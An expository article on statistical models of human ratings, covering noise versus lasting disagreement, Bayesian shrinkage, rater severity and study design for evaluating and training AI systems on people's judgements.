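# Probabilistic models of human ratings and the uncertainty in people's judgements

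## What ratings contain and what an average leaves out

A probabilistic model of ratings describes mathematically how a set of human judgements came about. It starts from latent (unobserved) quantities, such as the quality of an essay or the strictness of the teacher who marked it, and gives the probability of each possible mark for any values of those quantities. A statistician then uses the actual marks to estimate each essay's quality and each teacher's marking habits, along with the uncertainty in each estimate. Psychologists, mathematicians and medical statisticians built such models over the past century. AI developers now use them to train language models on people's preferences and to rank the finished systems.

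An item is whatever people rate, such as a photograph, a patient's record, an answer from an AI system, or the whole system. A rater is a person who judges items, also called an annotator, judge or worker in research papers. Ratings mostly come in three forms. With a category label, the rater picks one entry from a fixed list, as when a radiologist marks a lesion as benign or malignant. With a score, the rater places the item on an ordered scale, say from 1 to 5. With a comparison, the rater says which of two items is better, and some studies also allow a tie.

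People can both score and compare the same material. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how much language models' open-ended answers resemble each other, gathered both kinds of rating for 50 prompts. For each prompt, 15 answers received 25 scores each, from 1 to 5 (18,750 scores in total), and 10 pairs of answers received 25 comparisons each (12,500 in total). Twenty-five is many ratings for one item. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the most common model for comparisons, describes machine-learning data with hundreds of thousands of items, many of which have few comparisons. Such ratings are sparse, meaning that most raters have seen few items and most items have few ratings.

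### Noise, disagreement and estimation uncertainty

Suppose a judge at a wine competition gives a wine 88 points and an hour later, without knowing it, tastes a second glass from the same bottle and gives it 84. Her taste has not changed, so the four-point difference is within-person noise. A colleague dislikes oak and would consistently give this wine a lower score. The gap between his usual score and hers is disagreement, a lasting difference between people in how they judge the same item. The organiser wants to know the average score the wine would get from all the judges who might have sat on the panel, but she has scores from only four. Her considerable uncertainty about that average is called estimation uncertainty.

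The noise in wine judging is large. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, slipped three glasses from one bottle into flights of 30 wines and tested between 65 and 70 judges a year for four years. Only about 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave it anything from bronze to gold. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between the same judge's repeated tastings of a wine, from consensus, which is agreement between different judges on the same wine.

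More ratings reduce estimation uncertainty. They do not make any single judge steadier, and they do not bring two palates together. It also matters who gives the extra ratings. Let W be the variance of one judge's scores around that judge's own usual score, and D the variance of the judges' usual scores around the average judge's. If J judges, picked at random, each taste the wine R times, the standard error of their mean score (its typical distance from the average over all possible judges) is

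√((D + W/R) / J).

If the noise and the disagreement each have a standard deviation of 2 points, D and W are both 4. Four judges tasting once each then give a standard error of 1.4 points. If the same four taste three times each, it falls to 1.2, but using the same number of glasses for twelve judges tasting once each lowers it to 0.8. With the original four, it can never fall below 1 point, because repeat tastings average out the noise in each judge's ratings but not the disagreement between judges.

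How much of the variation is noise depends on the task. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) collected numerical judgements of images that show an event unclearly, and later had people judge images a second time. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.788 between a person's first and second scores and 0.673 between different people. Some of the apparent disagreement between people therefore comes from each person's own inconsistency. Dividing 0.673 by 0.788, a classical correction for unreliable measurements, suggests that two people's scores would correlate at about 0.85 without that inconsistency.

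Preferences between AI answers can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may be from a preference to a tie rather than reversals. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found its raters highly stable when they saw a pair of answers again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. But those raters scored how similar two answers were, which probably depends less on mood than which answer they would rather receive.

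When each person rates an item only once, nobody can tell noise from disagreement. Suppose half of a group picks answer X and half picks answer Y. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that at least three situations fit this split equally well. Everyone may be wavering and answering as if by coin toss, half the people may firmly prefer X and the other half Y, or everyone may find the answers equally good but have to choose one. Asking the same people again singles out the firm split, because people with firm preferences never contradict themselves, while the others do so half the time. In general, lasting disagreement can be measured as the variance between people in their average choice, with the choices coded as +1 and −1. Half of this variance equals how often two different people disagree minus how often one person disagrees with himself. Telling waverers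 from people who see a tie requires an option to express no preference.

A lasting difference between raters is not necessarily a difference of considered opinion. A rater who misread the instructions may well misjudge the same item in the same way twice. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) separates differences in how people interpret the criteria, which often stem from cultural, ideological or demographic background, from mismatches between the label a rater reports and the rater's own judgement. Inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions cause such mismatches. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting mistakes or clarifying the task when disagreement comes from human error or poor task design, but keeping and analysing the disagreement when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience.

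### What a plain average assumes

The usual way of combining ratings loses all of these distinctions. *Annotation, disagreement, and consensus*, a short overview, describes the convention in machine learning as having several people label each item and taking the majority vote. The equivalent for scores is the mean, and for comparisons it is the share that an item won. These summaries are easy to compute and explain, and they work well in some conditions.

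A majority vote treats raters as interchangeable. Suppose three people label an image as one of two things, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time. If the three are instead an expert who is right 95% of the time and two novices who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time, and it would be better to ask the expert alone. But a project seldom knows beforehand which rater is the expert.

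Averaging scores also means treating everyone as if they used the scale in the same way. Some judges are severe and give lower scores than their colleagues to the same wines. If every judge tastes every wine, this has little effect on the ranking, since a judge who marks everything 5 points low lowers every wine's mean by the same amount. But when each judge tastes only some of the wines, a wine's mean depends partly on which judges it gets. If two of its four judges mark 5 points low, its mean drops by 2.5 points. Comparisons have a similar weakness, because an item can win often by meeting weak opponents.

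When people rank items by their average ratings, they give an average of two ratings the same weight as an average of a hundred.

### Two approvals out of two, ninety out of a hundred

Suppose 2 of 2 raters approve of item A, and 90 of 100 raters approve of item B. The averages are 100% and 90%, so A ranks first. Few people who saw the counts would accept that ranking, and a short calculation shows what is wrong with it.

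An item's approval rate, θ, is the share of all possible raters who would approve of it. The likelihood is the probability of the observed ratings for a given θ. For item A, which has two approvals, it is θ × θ. This is 0.81 if θ is 0.9 and 0.25 if θ is 0.5, so the two ratings favour 0.9 over 0.5 by only about three to one. For item B, which has 90 approvals in 100 ratings, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁹⁰ × (1 − θ)¹⁰, and the ratings favour 0.9 over 0.5 by about 10¹⁶ to one. The plain average is the value of θ that makes the likelihood largest. For item A that value is 1, which would mean that every possible rater would approve, and two ratings cannot support that claim.

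The prior describes how likely we consider each value of θ before seeing any ratings. A uniform prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To get the posterior, which describes how likely each value is after seeing the ratings, we multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale so that the total probability is 1. For item A, the posterior density is 3θ², with a mean of 0.75. Under a uniform prior, k approvals from n raters give a posterior mean of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the share of approvals after adding one approval and one rejection to the data. For item B, the posterior mean is 91/102, or about 0.89, so B now ranks first.

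The posterior also gives the usual 95% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the posterior probability. For item A, the probability that the rate lies below θ is θ³, so setting θ³ to 0.025 and 0.975 gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.99. For item B, the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94. The two intervals overlap, and the chance that A's approval rate is higher than B's is 29%. Statisticians call this model the beta-binomial because the posterior is a beta distribution and the counts follow a binomial distribution.

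The choice of prior matters most when there are few ratings. Suppose nine in ten raters typically approved of earlier items of the same kind, and we give this experience the weight of ten ratings. The posterior means become 11/12, or 0.92, for A and 99/110, or 0.90, for B, so A ranks first again. A's estimate has risen from 0.75, while B's has hardly changed. With either prior, A's estimate moves from 100% towards the typical value under that prior. This effect is called shrinkage, and it weakens as ratings accumulate. Because A has only two ratings, the ranking depends on the prior, so anyone who uses such a model should be able to explain where the prior came from.

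The interval covers only estimation uncertainty. Ten of B's hundred raters withheld approval, but the count doesn't show whether they would do so again tomorrow. The calculation also treats the ratings as independent draws from the population of interest. For the 51 matching choices out of 75 in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the same calculation gives an interval from about 0.57 to 0.77, which is probably too narrow because the 75 choices came from only ten people.

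### Where the models come from

The main models come from largely separate fields. In psychology, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted a scale for things without a physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from a single observer who judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and extended the method to groups on the assumption that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". The mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. His paper, which many writers date to 1929 but Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, dates to 1928, also shows that if all players meet equally often and the results link them all together, his model ranks them exactly as their total scores do. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and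 Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, and *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes them on its use for comparing experimental treatments. In educational testing, the Danish statistician Georg Rasch had to follow the progress of poor readers who had taken harder texts as they improved. As Wright recounts in *The origin of the Rasch model*, Rasch gave each person an ability and each test item a difficulty, and estimated the two separately, in work published in 1960. The model for category labels came from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The Bradley-Terry model has since spread furthest, and Fang and colleagues trace it from chess into the reward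 models that score a language model's answers during training, and into the rankings of the language models themselves.

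## Deciding what the ratings are meant to estimate

Anyone who models ratings first has to decide what the ratings are meant to estimate. It may be a fact, such as the patient's true condition in the records that Dawid and Skene analysed, or a quality that exists only in people's judgements, such as the excellence of handwriting, which Thurstone wanted to measure.

The target may be a fact, such as whether a tumour is malignant, in which case the model gives each item one true label and treats every other label as a mistake. It may instead be the average or majority view of a population, as when a company wants to know whether most customers would like a new style of reply. The raters are then a sample of that population, and a rater in the minority has not made a mistake. Sometimes the whole spread of opinion matters, for instance when a joke amuses most people and deeply offends one in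 ten. The model then has to estimate the share of people who would give each answer, perhaps separately for different groups. Finally, a system that adapts to its user needs an estimate of that person's preference. Its model estimates a separate quantity for each person from their own ratings, and also draws on other people's ratings when that person has given only a few.

### Ten raters who split six to four

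Suppose ten people look at a blurred photograph of an animal, and six say it is a wolf while four say it is a dog. Each rater is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the animal is a wolf, the probability of these votes is 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴. If it is a dog, the probability is 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴. The first probability is (0.8/0.2)² = 16 times the second, so the probability of a wolf is 16/17, or 94%. This result depends only on the two-vote lead, so two votes to none would give the same answer.

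Now suppose ten people say whether a comment is rude, and again six say yes and four say no. We want to know what share of all people would say yes. With a uniform prior, the estimate is 7/12, or 0.58, and the 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83. The probability that most people would say yes is only 73%.

The estimates move further apart as raters are added, if the votes stay at 60% to 40%:

| Quantity | 6 of 10 | 60 of 100 | 600 of 1,000 | Tends to |
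|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that "yes" is the true answer, if each rater is right 80% of the time | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Share of people who would say yes (95% interval) | 0.58 (0.31–0.83) | 0.60 (0.50–0.69) | 0.60 (0.57–0.63) | 0.60 |
| Probability that most people would say yes | 73% | 98% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Probability that the next person says yes | 58% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

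As we add raters, a model that assumes a true answer becomes certain of it, while the share of raters who give that answer settles at 0.6. The next person's answer remains uncertain however many raters we add. To predict it better, we would need to know something about that person.

The votes can also be evidence against the assumptions. Ten raters who are each right 80% of the time split 6 to 4 or more evenly in about 12% of cases, but a hundred such raters would split 60 to 40 or more evenly only about four times in a million. If we saw such a split among a hundred raters, we should conclude that they are less accurate than we thought, that their errors are not independent, or that the question has no single answer. If we lower the assumed accuracy to 60%, a 6-to-4 vote makes "yes" only 69% probable, but a 60-to-40 vote still makes it more than 99.9% probable. So a better estimate of the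 raters' accuracy doesn't prevent us from choosing the wrong target.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of paired AI answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored both answers in each pair. The paper counts preferences as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

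The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
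| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the AI system says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste or unclear requests, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors, but their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. They inferred the causes from the texts, and when three of them independently labelled the same pairs, they agreed only moderately. Also, when a rater judges a pair only once, we can't tell whether the rating reflects a stable preference or would change if the rater were asked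 again.

Studies in which people rated the same items twice have had very different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the raters' scores barely changed on repetition, but the raters agreed only weakly with each other about how similar two answers were in meaning. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.33. Most of their disagreement was therefore probably lasting. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored the subjectivity of some texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores but at 0.68 with each other, although the raters had hardly agreed at all the first time. Perhaps they had come to understand the task in the same way.

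Few projects can make this comparison. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of language processing research, found that studies rarely report how well raters agree with themselves.

### The case for removing inconsistent ratings

If a rater has no settled view, keeping her answer as one more opinion credits her with an opinion she never had. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models on people's ratings. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion.

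The first dataset Ghafouri and colleagues used, PRISM, contains scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and some people scored an identical exchange more than once. The researchers took 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and judged the likely cause of each. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the content gave the rater little reason to prefer anything. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 cases the rater seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers picked only large changes, we can learn from these numbers why scores change but not how often.

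The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts contain the same request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues found that a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

They then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the majority label. For each rater, they calculated the variance of the scores within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, and divided it by the variance of the rater's scores on random sets of prompts. They called raters with a high ratio inconsistent. The more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent raters makes the panel stricter. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority label, with a score of 50 as the threshold for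 harmful.

They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the label of 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, though, it flips 17 of 150 labels, or about 11%, compared with a vote among all raters. Letting only the inconsistent raters vote flips 11 labels compared with the same vote. The published figure seems to combine the two comparisons, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

Even these 17 changes are not clearly corrections. The ratio isn't based on repeated answers to the same question. Li and colleagues chose their prompts from variants written at eleven levels of harm, so a theme can include both innocent questions and dangerous requests. A careful rater who tells them apart will give widely varying scores within the theme and may count as inconsistent. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some labels. The repeated exchanges in PRISM are better evidence that some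 ratings contain no stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better reward models.

### The case for keeping the variation

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that raters make mistakes, such as slips of attention, but objects that majority votes discard plausible answers along with the mistakes. She calls plausible differences "human label variation" rather than "disagreement", because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold. She thinks a single true label makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. She also warns that dropping the items on which raters disagree wastes data and can make the trained system worse.

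Variation in people's labels can be useful even when there is a true answer. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels for 10,000 tiny photographs, about 51 for each. Every photograph in this dataset, CIFAR-10H, belongs to one of ten categories, such as cat, dog or ship. If some people label a photograph as a cat and others as a dog, it probably resembles both, and a classifier can learn from that.

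To use this information, the researchers replaced the usual hard label, which names one category, with a soft label, which gives the share of raters who chose each category. If p(c) is the share of people who chose category c and q(c) is the probability that the classifier gives it, training minimises

−Σ p(c) log q(c),

where the sum runs over all categories. This is smallest when q equals p. With a hard label, a 6-to-4 split would push the classifier towards 100% for the majority's answer, while the soft label makes 60% the best prediction. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of classifier both ways. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on photographs like those in training and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least similar ones. The classifiers also became much less confident when they were wrong. The gains in accuracy are modest, and 51 labels per item is more than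 most projects can afford. The standard error of a 60% share is 7 percentage points with 51 raters but 15 with ten, so a soft label from a few people is itself only a rough estimate. It also includes the answers of anyone who clicked at random.

### Finding out which case applies

Tests can show why raters disagree, but they can't determine what the ratings should estimate. A moderator, for example, must either delete a comment or leave it up, even when people have good reasons to disagree about it, and so has to decide whose opinion should count.

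If the question is factual, an outside check such as a biopsy can show which raters were right. For questions without such a check, raters or experts can review the reasons behind each label. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explain each choice. At least a month later, the same four people judged all the explanations without being told who had written them. They accepted 88.6% of their own explanations.

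In one item, raters read that a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and had to judge the claim that it can cost as much as $5. One rater accepted the claim, apparently after reading cents as dollars, and later withdrew that answer. Another called the claim a contradiction and also withdrew the answer, though two colleagues found it defensible. The researchers had picked 500 items from a set known for disagreement. After raters reviewed their own answers, the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. It fell to 1.28 if a label instead needed the support of at least two colleagues. So the raters had made real mistakes, but much of the variation remained after they reconsidered. Review by colleagues removes more labels, but some of these may be sound minority readings.

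Repeating questions is cheaper, but it misses consistent differences in how people understand the task. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

Researchers can also check whether the same people keep disagreeing with the same others, since random mistakes would not produce stable groups. The *NUTMEG* model (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each item a separate true label for every group of raters. Each rater has their own probability of giving their group's label, and otherwise answers according to a personal habit that ignores the item. In simulations with a minority of 20%, majority voting and older models missed more of the minority's labels as the groups differed on more items, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. However, the simulated raters fitted the model's assumptions, including that all attentive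 members of a group agree. The researcher must also specify who belongs to which group, and background information may be a poor guide. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variance in harm scores, or 7% when traits could act in combination.

*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that infers groups of raters from the ratings alone. Ten people of similar background judged whether each of 3,000 social media comments on immigration was racist. The model divided them into groups of six and four, each with its own scale of how racist the comments were. The two scales had a correlation of 0.60 and differed mainly on comments with political content. But the person who called the fewest comments racist (379) was in the same group as one of the people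 who used the label most often. Two people can rank comments similarly from least to most racist and still disagree on many labels, because one has a higher threshold for calling a comment racist. In a model without a separate threshold for each rater, this difference in strictness could appear as a difference in outlook.

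## Collecting ratings that a model can use

Once researchers have decided what to estimate, they need to collect ratings that contain the relevant information, because no model can make up for its absence later. What they can learn depends on the form and number of ratings, who rates which items, and how raters see the items.

### Scores, comparisons or both

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts both score and compare 150 Chinese paintings, 50 of each of three kinds. Five experts for each kind scored all 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition, and compared half of all possible pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into rankings and measured how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for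 scores. The experts made twelve times as many comparisons as they gave scores, which could by itself make the rankings steadier, but comparisons still led to higher agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that raters agreed more when they compared items than when they scored them, and that comparing was faster.

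Comparisons avoid the problem that one person's 4 is another person's 3, but they give no information about the overall level of quality. If every painting became better by the same amount, the comparisons would stay the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed the ranking on the 1-to-5 scale using paintings on which the experts' scores agreed closely.

Comparisons can also rank items that raters never compared directly. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, A is probably better than D. But 100 items form 4,950 pairs, and comparing two of the worst items helps little in finding the best. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, therefore suggest starting mainly with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the contenders, then comparing those with each other. In their simulations, this approach beat the few existing methods.

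Some AI developers collect scores and comparisons together. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, raters scored two answers to the same prompt separately, then chose the better one, marking it as slightly or much better, or called a tie. An average of 65 raters shared the work on each evaluation of 800 pairs.

### How many ratings per item

Suppose we can pay for 600 ratings of an AI system's answers and want to know their average quality. The true quality of the answers has a variance of 0.25, and a single rating varies around the true quality with a variance of 1. If we have N answers rated K times each, the sampling variance of the system's mean score is

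0.25/N + 1/(N × K).

The second term is always 1/600, because we always buy 600 ratings. The total is about 0.0029 with 200 answers rated three times each, and 0.0021 with 600 answers rated once each. So if we want only the mean, rating new answers is better than rating the same ones again.

This calculation leaves out differences in severity between raters. If five raters share the work equally and their severity has a variance of 0.09, the variance of their average severity is 0.09/5 = 0.018, more than eight times the variance from all other sources in the better design. With sixty raters, the variance of the average severity would be 0.0015.

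| Design | Items and noise | Severity | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 answers rated three times, 5 raters | 0.0029 | 0.0180 | 0.145 |
| 600 answers rated once, 5 raters | 0.0021 | 0.0180 | 0.142 |
| 200 answers rated three times, 60 raters | 0.0029 | 0.0015 | 0.066 |
| 600 answers rated once, 60 raters | 0.0021 | 0.0015 | 0.060 |

Tripling the number of answers hardly helps here, while hiring more raters more than halves the error.

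Severity matters less when we only want to know which of two systems is better. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the statistical theory behind such calculations, distinguishes errors that change the order of the items from errors that shift all scores up or down. If the same five raters each rate an equal share of the answers from both systems, and each is equally strict with both, their severity cancels out of the difference between the systems' scores. With 600 answers per system, the standard error of that difference is then 0.065, compared with 0.20 if each system has its own five raters.

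A planner needs to estimate these variances, and can do so from a small pilot in which every rater rates every item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes how to project the error of a planned study from these estimates.

Experiments have led to opposite advice on how many ratings to collect per item. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three professional translators mark errors in translation systems' output for each document, then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. Rankings of the systems were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found in simulations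 that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that as many as 100 can be a better use of a fixed budget.

The two groups wanted to estimate different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average quality, as in the budget example. Homan and colleagues tested how closely AI models reproduce people's ratings of each item, and a single noisy rating is a poor guide to the views of a whole population. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of ratings per item also depends on how one measures success. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and simulated two models, one of which gave random answers 30% of the time. They could tell the models apart with 1,000 ratings, 100 on each of ten conversations, when they measured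 how well each model matched the spread of people's answers. When they counted only the most common answer, they needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation.

With only one rating per item, we can't separate differences between items from differences between ratings of the same item. In the budget example, we would see a total variance of 1.25 but couldn't tell that 0.25 comes from the answers and 1 from the ratings. We also couldn't see which answers people disagree about or catch a mistaken rating by comparing it with a second one.

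One compromise is to add raters only where the first ones disagree. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, asked people whether source texts supported the sentences in AI answers. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. After training, individual raters were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If raters' errors were independent, pairs who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time, so raters probably tended to make the same mistakes on hard sentences.

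This method suits questions with a true answer. It can mislead us if we want to know how many people find a joke offensive. When 60% of people would say yes, two raters agree 52% of the time, and we would then stop collecting ratings and record a divisive joke as undisputed.

### Who rates what

Suppose Anna and Ben mark essays 1 to 50, Carla and David mark essays 51 to 100, and the second pair's marks are one point lower on average. Carla and David may be stricter, or their essays may be worse. To see why the marks can't settle this, write each one as

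mark = quality of the essay − severity of the rater + noise.

If we add one point to the quality of essays 51 to 100 and one point to Carla's and David's severity, every expected mark stays the same. The difference in severity between the two pairs is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited marks of this kind would not determine it. A Bayesian model would still produce an estimate, but the prior would determine how much of the gap is attributed to the raters.

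If Carla also marks some of the first 50 essays, we can compare her marks with Anna's and Ben's on those essays to find her severity relative to theirs. Her marks on the other essays then let us place David and those essays on the same scale. In general, we can draw a network with a line between each rater and every item that person has rated. If the network is connected, meaning that we can get from any rater or item to any other along these lines, the differences between all raters and between all items are identifiable. Only the zero point is still undetermined, and we can fix it by setting the average severity to zero.

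A connected network may still have weak links. With a noise variance of 1, the difference between two raters' marks on a single shared essay has a standard error of 1.4 points. The raters would need to share about 22 essays to reduce that error to 0.3, the standard deviation of severity in the budget example.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, planned for such links in a project with 11,143 raters and 50,070 social media comments. Each rater judged 20 ordinary comments and six from a common reference set. They divided the ordinary comments into groups of four and put each group in four different batches, so that each rater overlapped with various others. They also spread the expected severity of the comments within each batch, because ratings of mild comments alone give little information about how a rater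 would judge extreme ones. The reference comments took up almost a quarter of the work, but they proved useful again when Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations, to place AI raters on the same scale as people.

If each item has only one rating, the network splits into a separate part for each rater. We can still connect the raters through something their items have in common, such as the AI system that produced them, if we assign the items at random. Riley and colleagues recommend giving one rater all systems' translations of the same document, so the rater's severity also cancels out of the comparison. In their English–German data, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeated study would confirm all the significant differences between systems.

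Using separate groups of raters means we need more ratings, even when we don't want to estimate severity. Pandita and colleagues also used comments that raters had judged for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. When their simulation accounted for these batches, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart rose from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and from 500 to 1,000 on others.

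### Rater effects in an AI agent's evaluation

A change of raters can even hide a system's progress. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, working paper, October 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They used a checklist covering nine aspects of each interview, which the researchers averaged into an index. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance in the index between recordings. Batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%, so the scores depended much more on who reviewed an interview than on when it took place.

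Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, and reviewer B joined in May. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the batch's average by about 0.34 standard deviations. The raw average had risen by only 0.13 since early May, but the improvement was 0.48 after adjusting for the reviewers. Reviewer A's scores alone also showed a clear upward trend over the whole period.

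The reviewers' strictness depended on the type of question. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays in the agent's replies, where they had to judge when a pause was too long. They largely agreed on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing. But B was less likely than A to report a critical failure, so adjusting all of B's scores by the same amount would have introduced new errors.

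Zhang and Esposito advise giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on all batches. They also recommend estimating the differences between raters within batches before reporting any trend, and treating a new version of an AI judge as a new rater. The advice is sound, but the 16.2% comes from only three reviewers, one of whom scored part of one batch, and raters on other teams may differ far less or far more. The gap between reviewers A and B also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across batches, so their severity was not quite constant. If both had become more lenient at the same time, the agent would have seemed to improve.

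### Repeated items

Repeat ratings can separate noise from disagreement even if they are a small share of the total, but they should come late enough that people don't remember their first answers. If 60 of our 600 ratings are repeats and people give the same answer 70% of the time, the standard error of that rate is about 6 percentage points.

The repeated items should cover every kind of answer, because some answers are much less stable than others. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) describes a study in which 72 fingerprint examiners judged 25 items again. They repeated 90% of their decisions that two prints came from different people and 89% of those that the prints matched, but only 68% of their "inconclusive" verdicts. Examiners also had to give a reason for an inconclusive verdict, and they repeated the reason "insufficient" only 21% of the time. A pilot with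 repeated items can show that the answers to such a question are too unstable to be worth collecting.

### Ties and the order of presentation

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines human and AI judgements. It also proves two results about comparisons that hold for any method of analysing them.

If raters must choose between two answers, their choices can't show how often they find the answers equally good. Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A, t the share who see a tie, and a the share of those who pick A when forced to choose. The share of votes for A is then

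q = p + a × t.

We observe only q. Suppose A gets 60% of the votes, and people who see a tie choose at random, so a is 0.5. It could be that 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B and nobody sees a tie. It could also be that 20% prefer A, 80% see a tie and nobody prefers B, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 is also 0.6. Any share of ties from 0 to 80% fits the votes equally well, however many people we ask.

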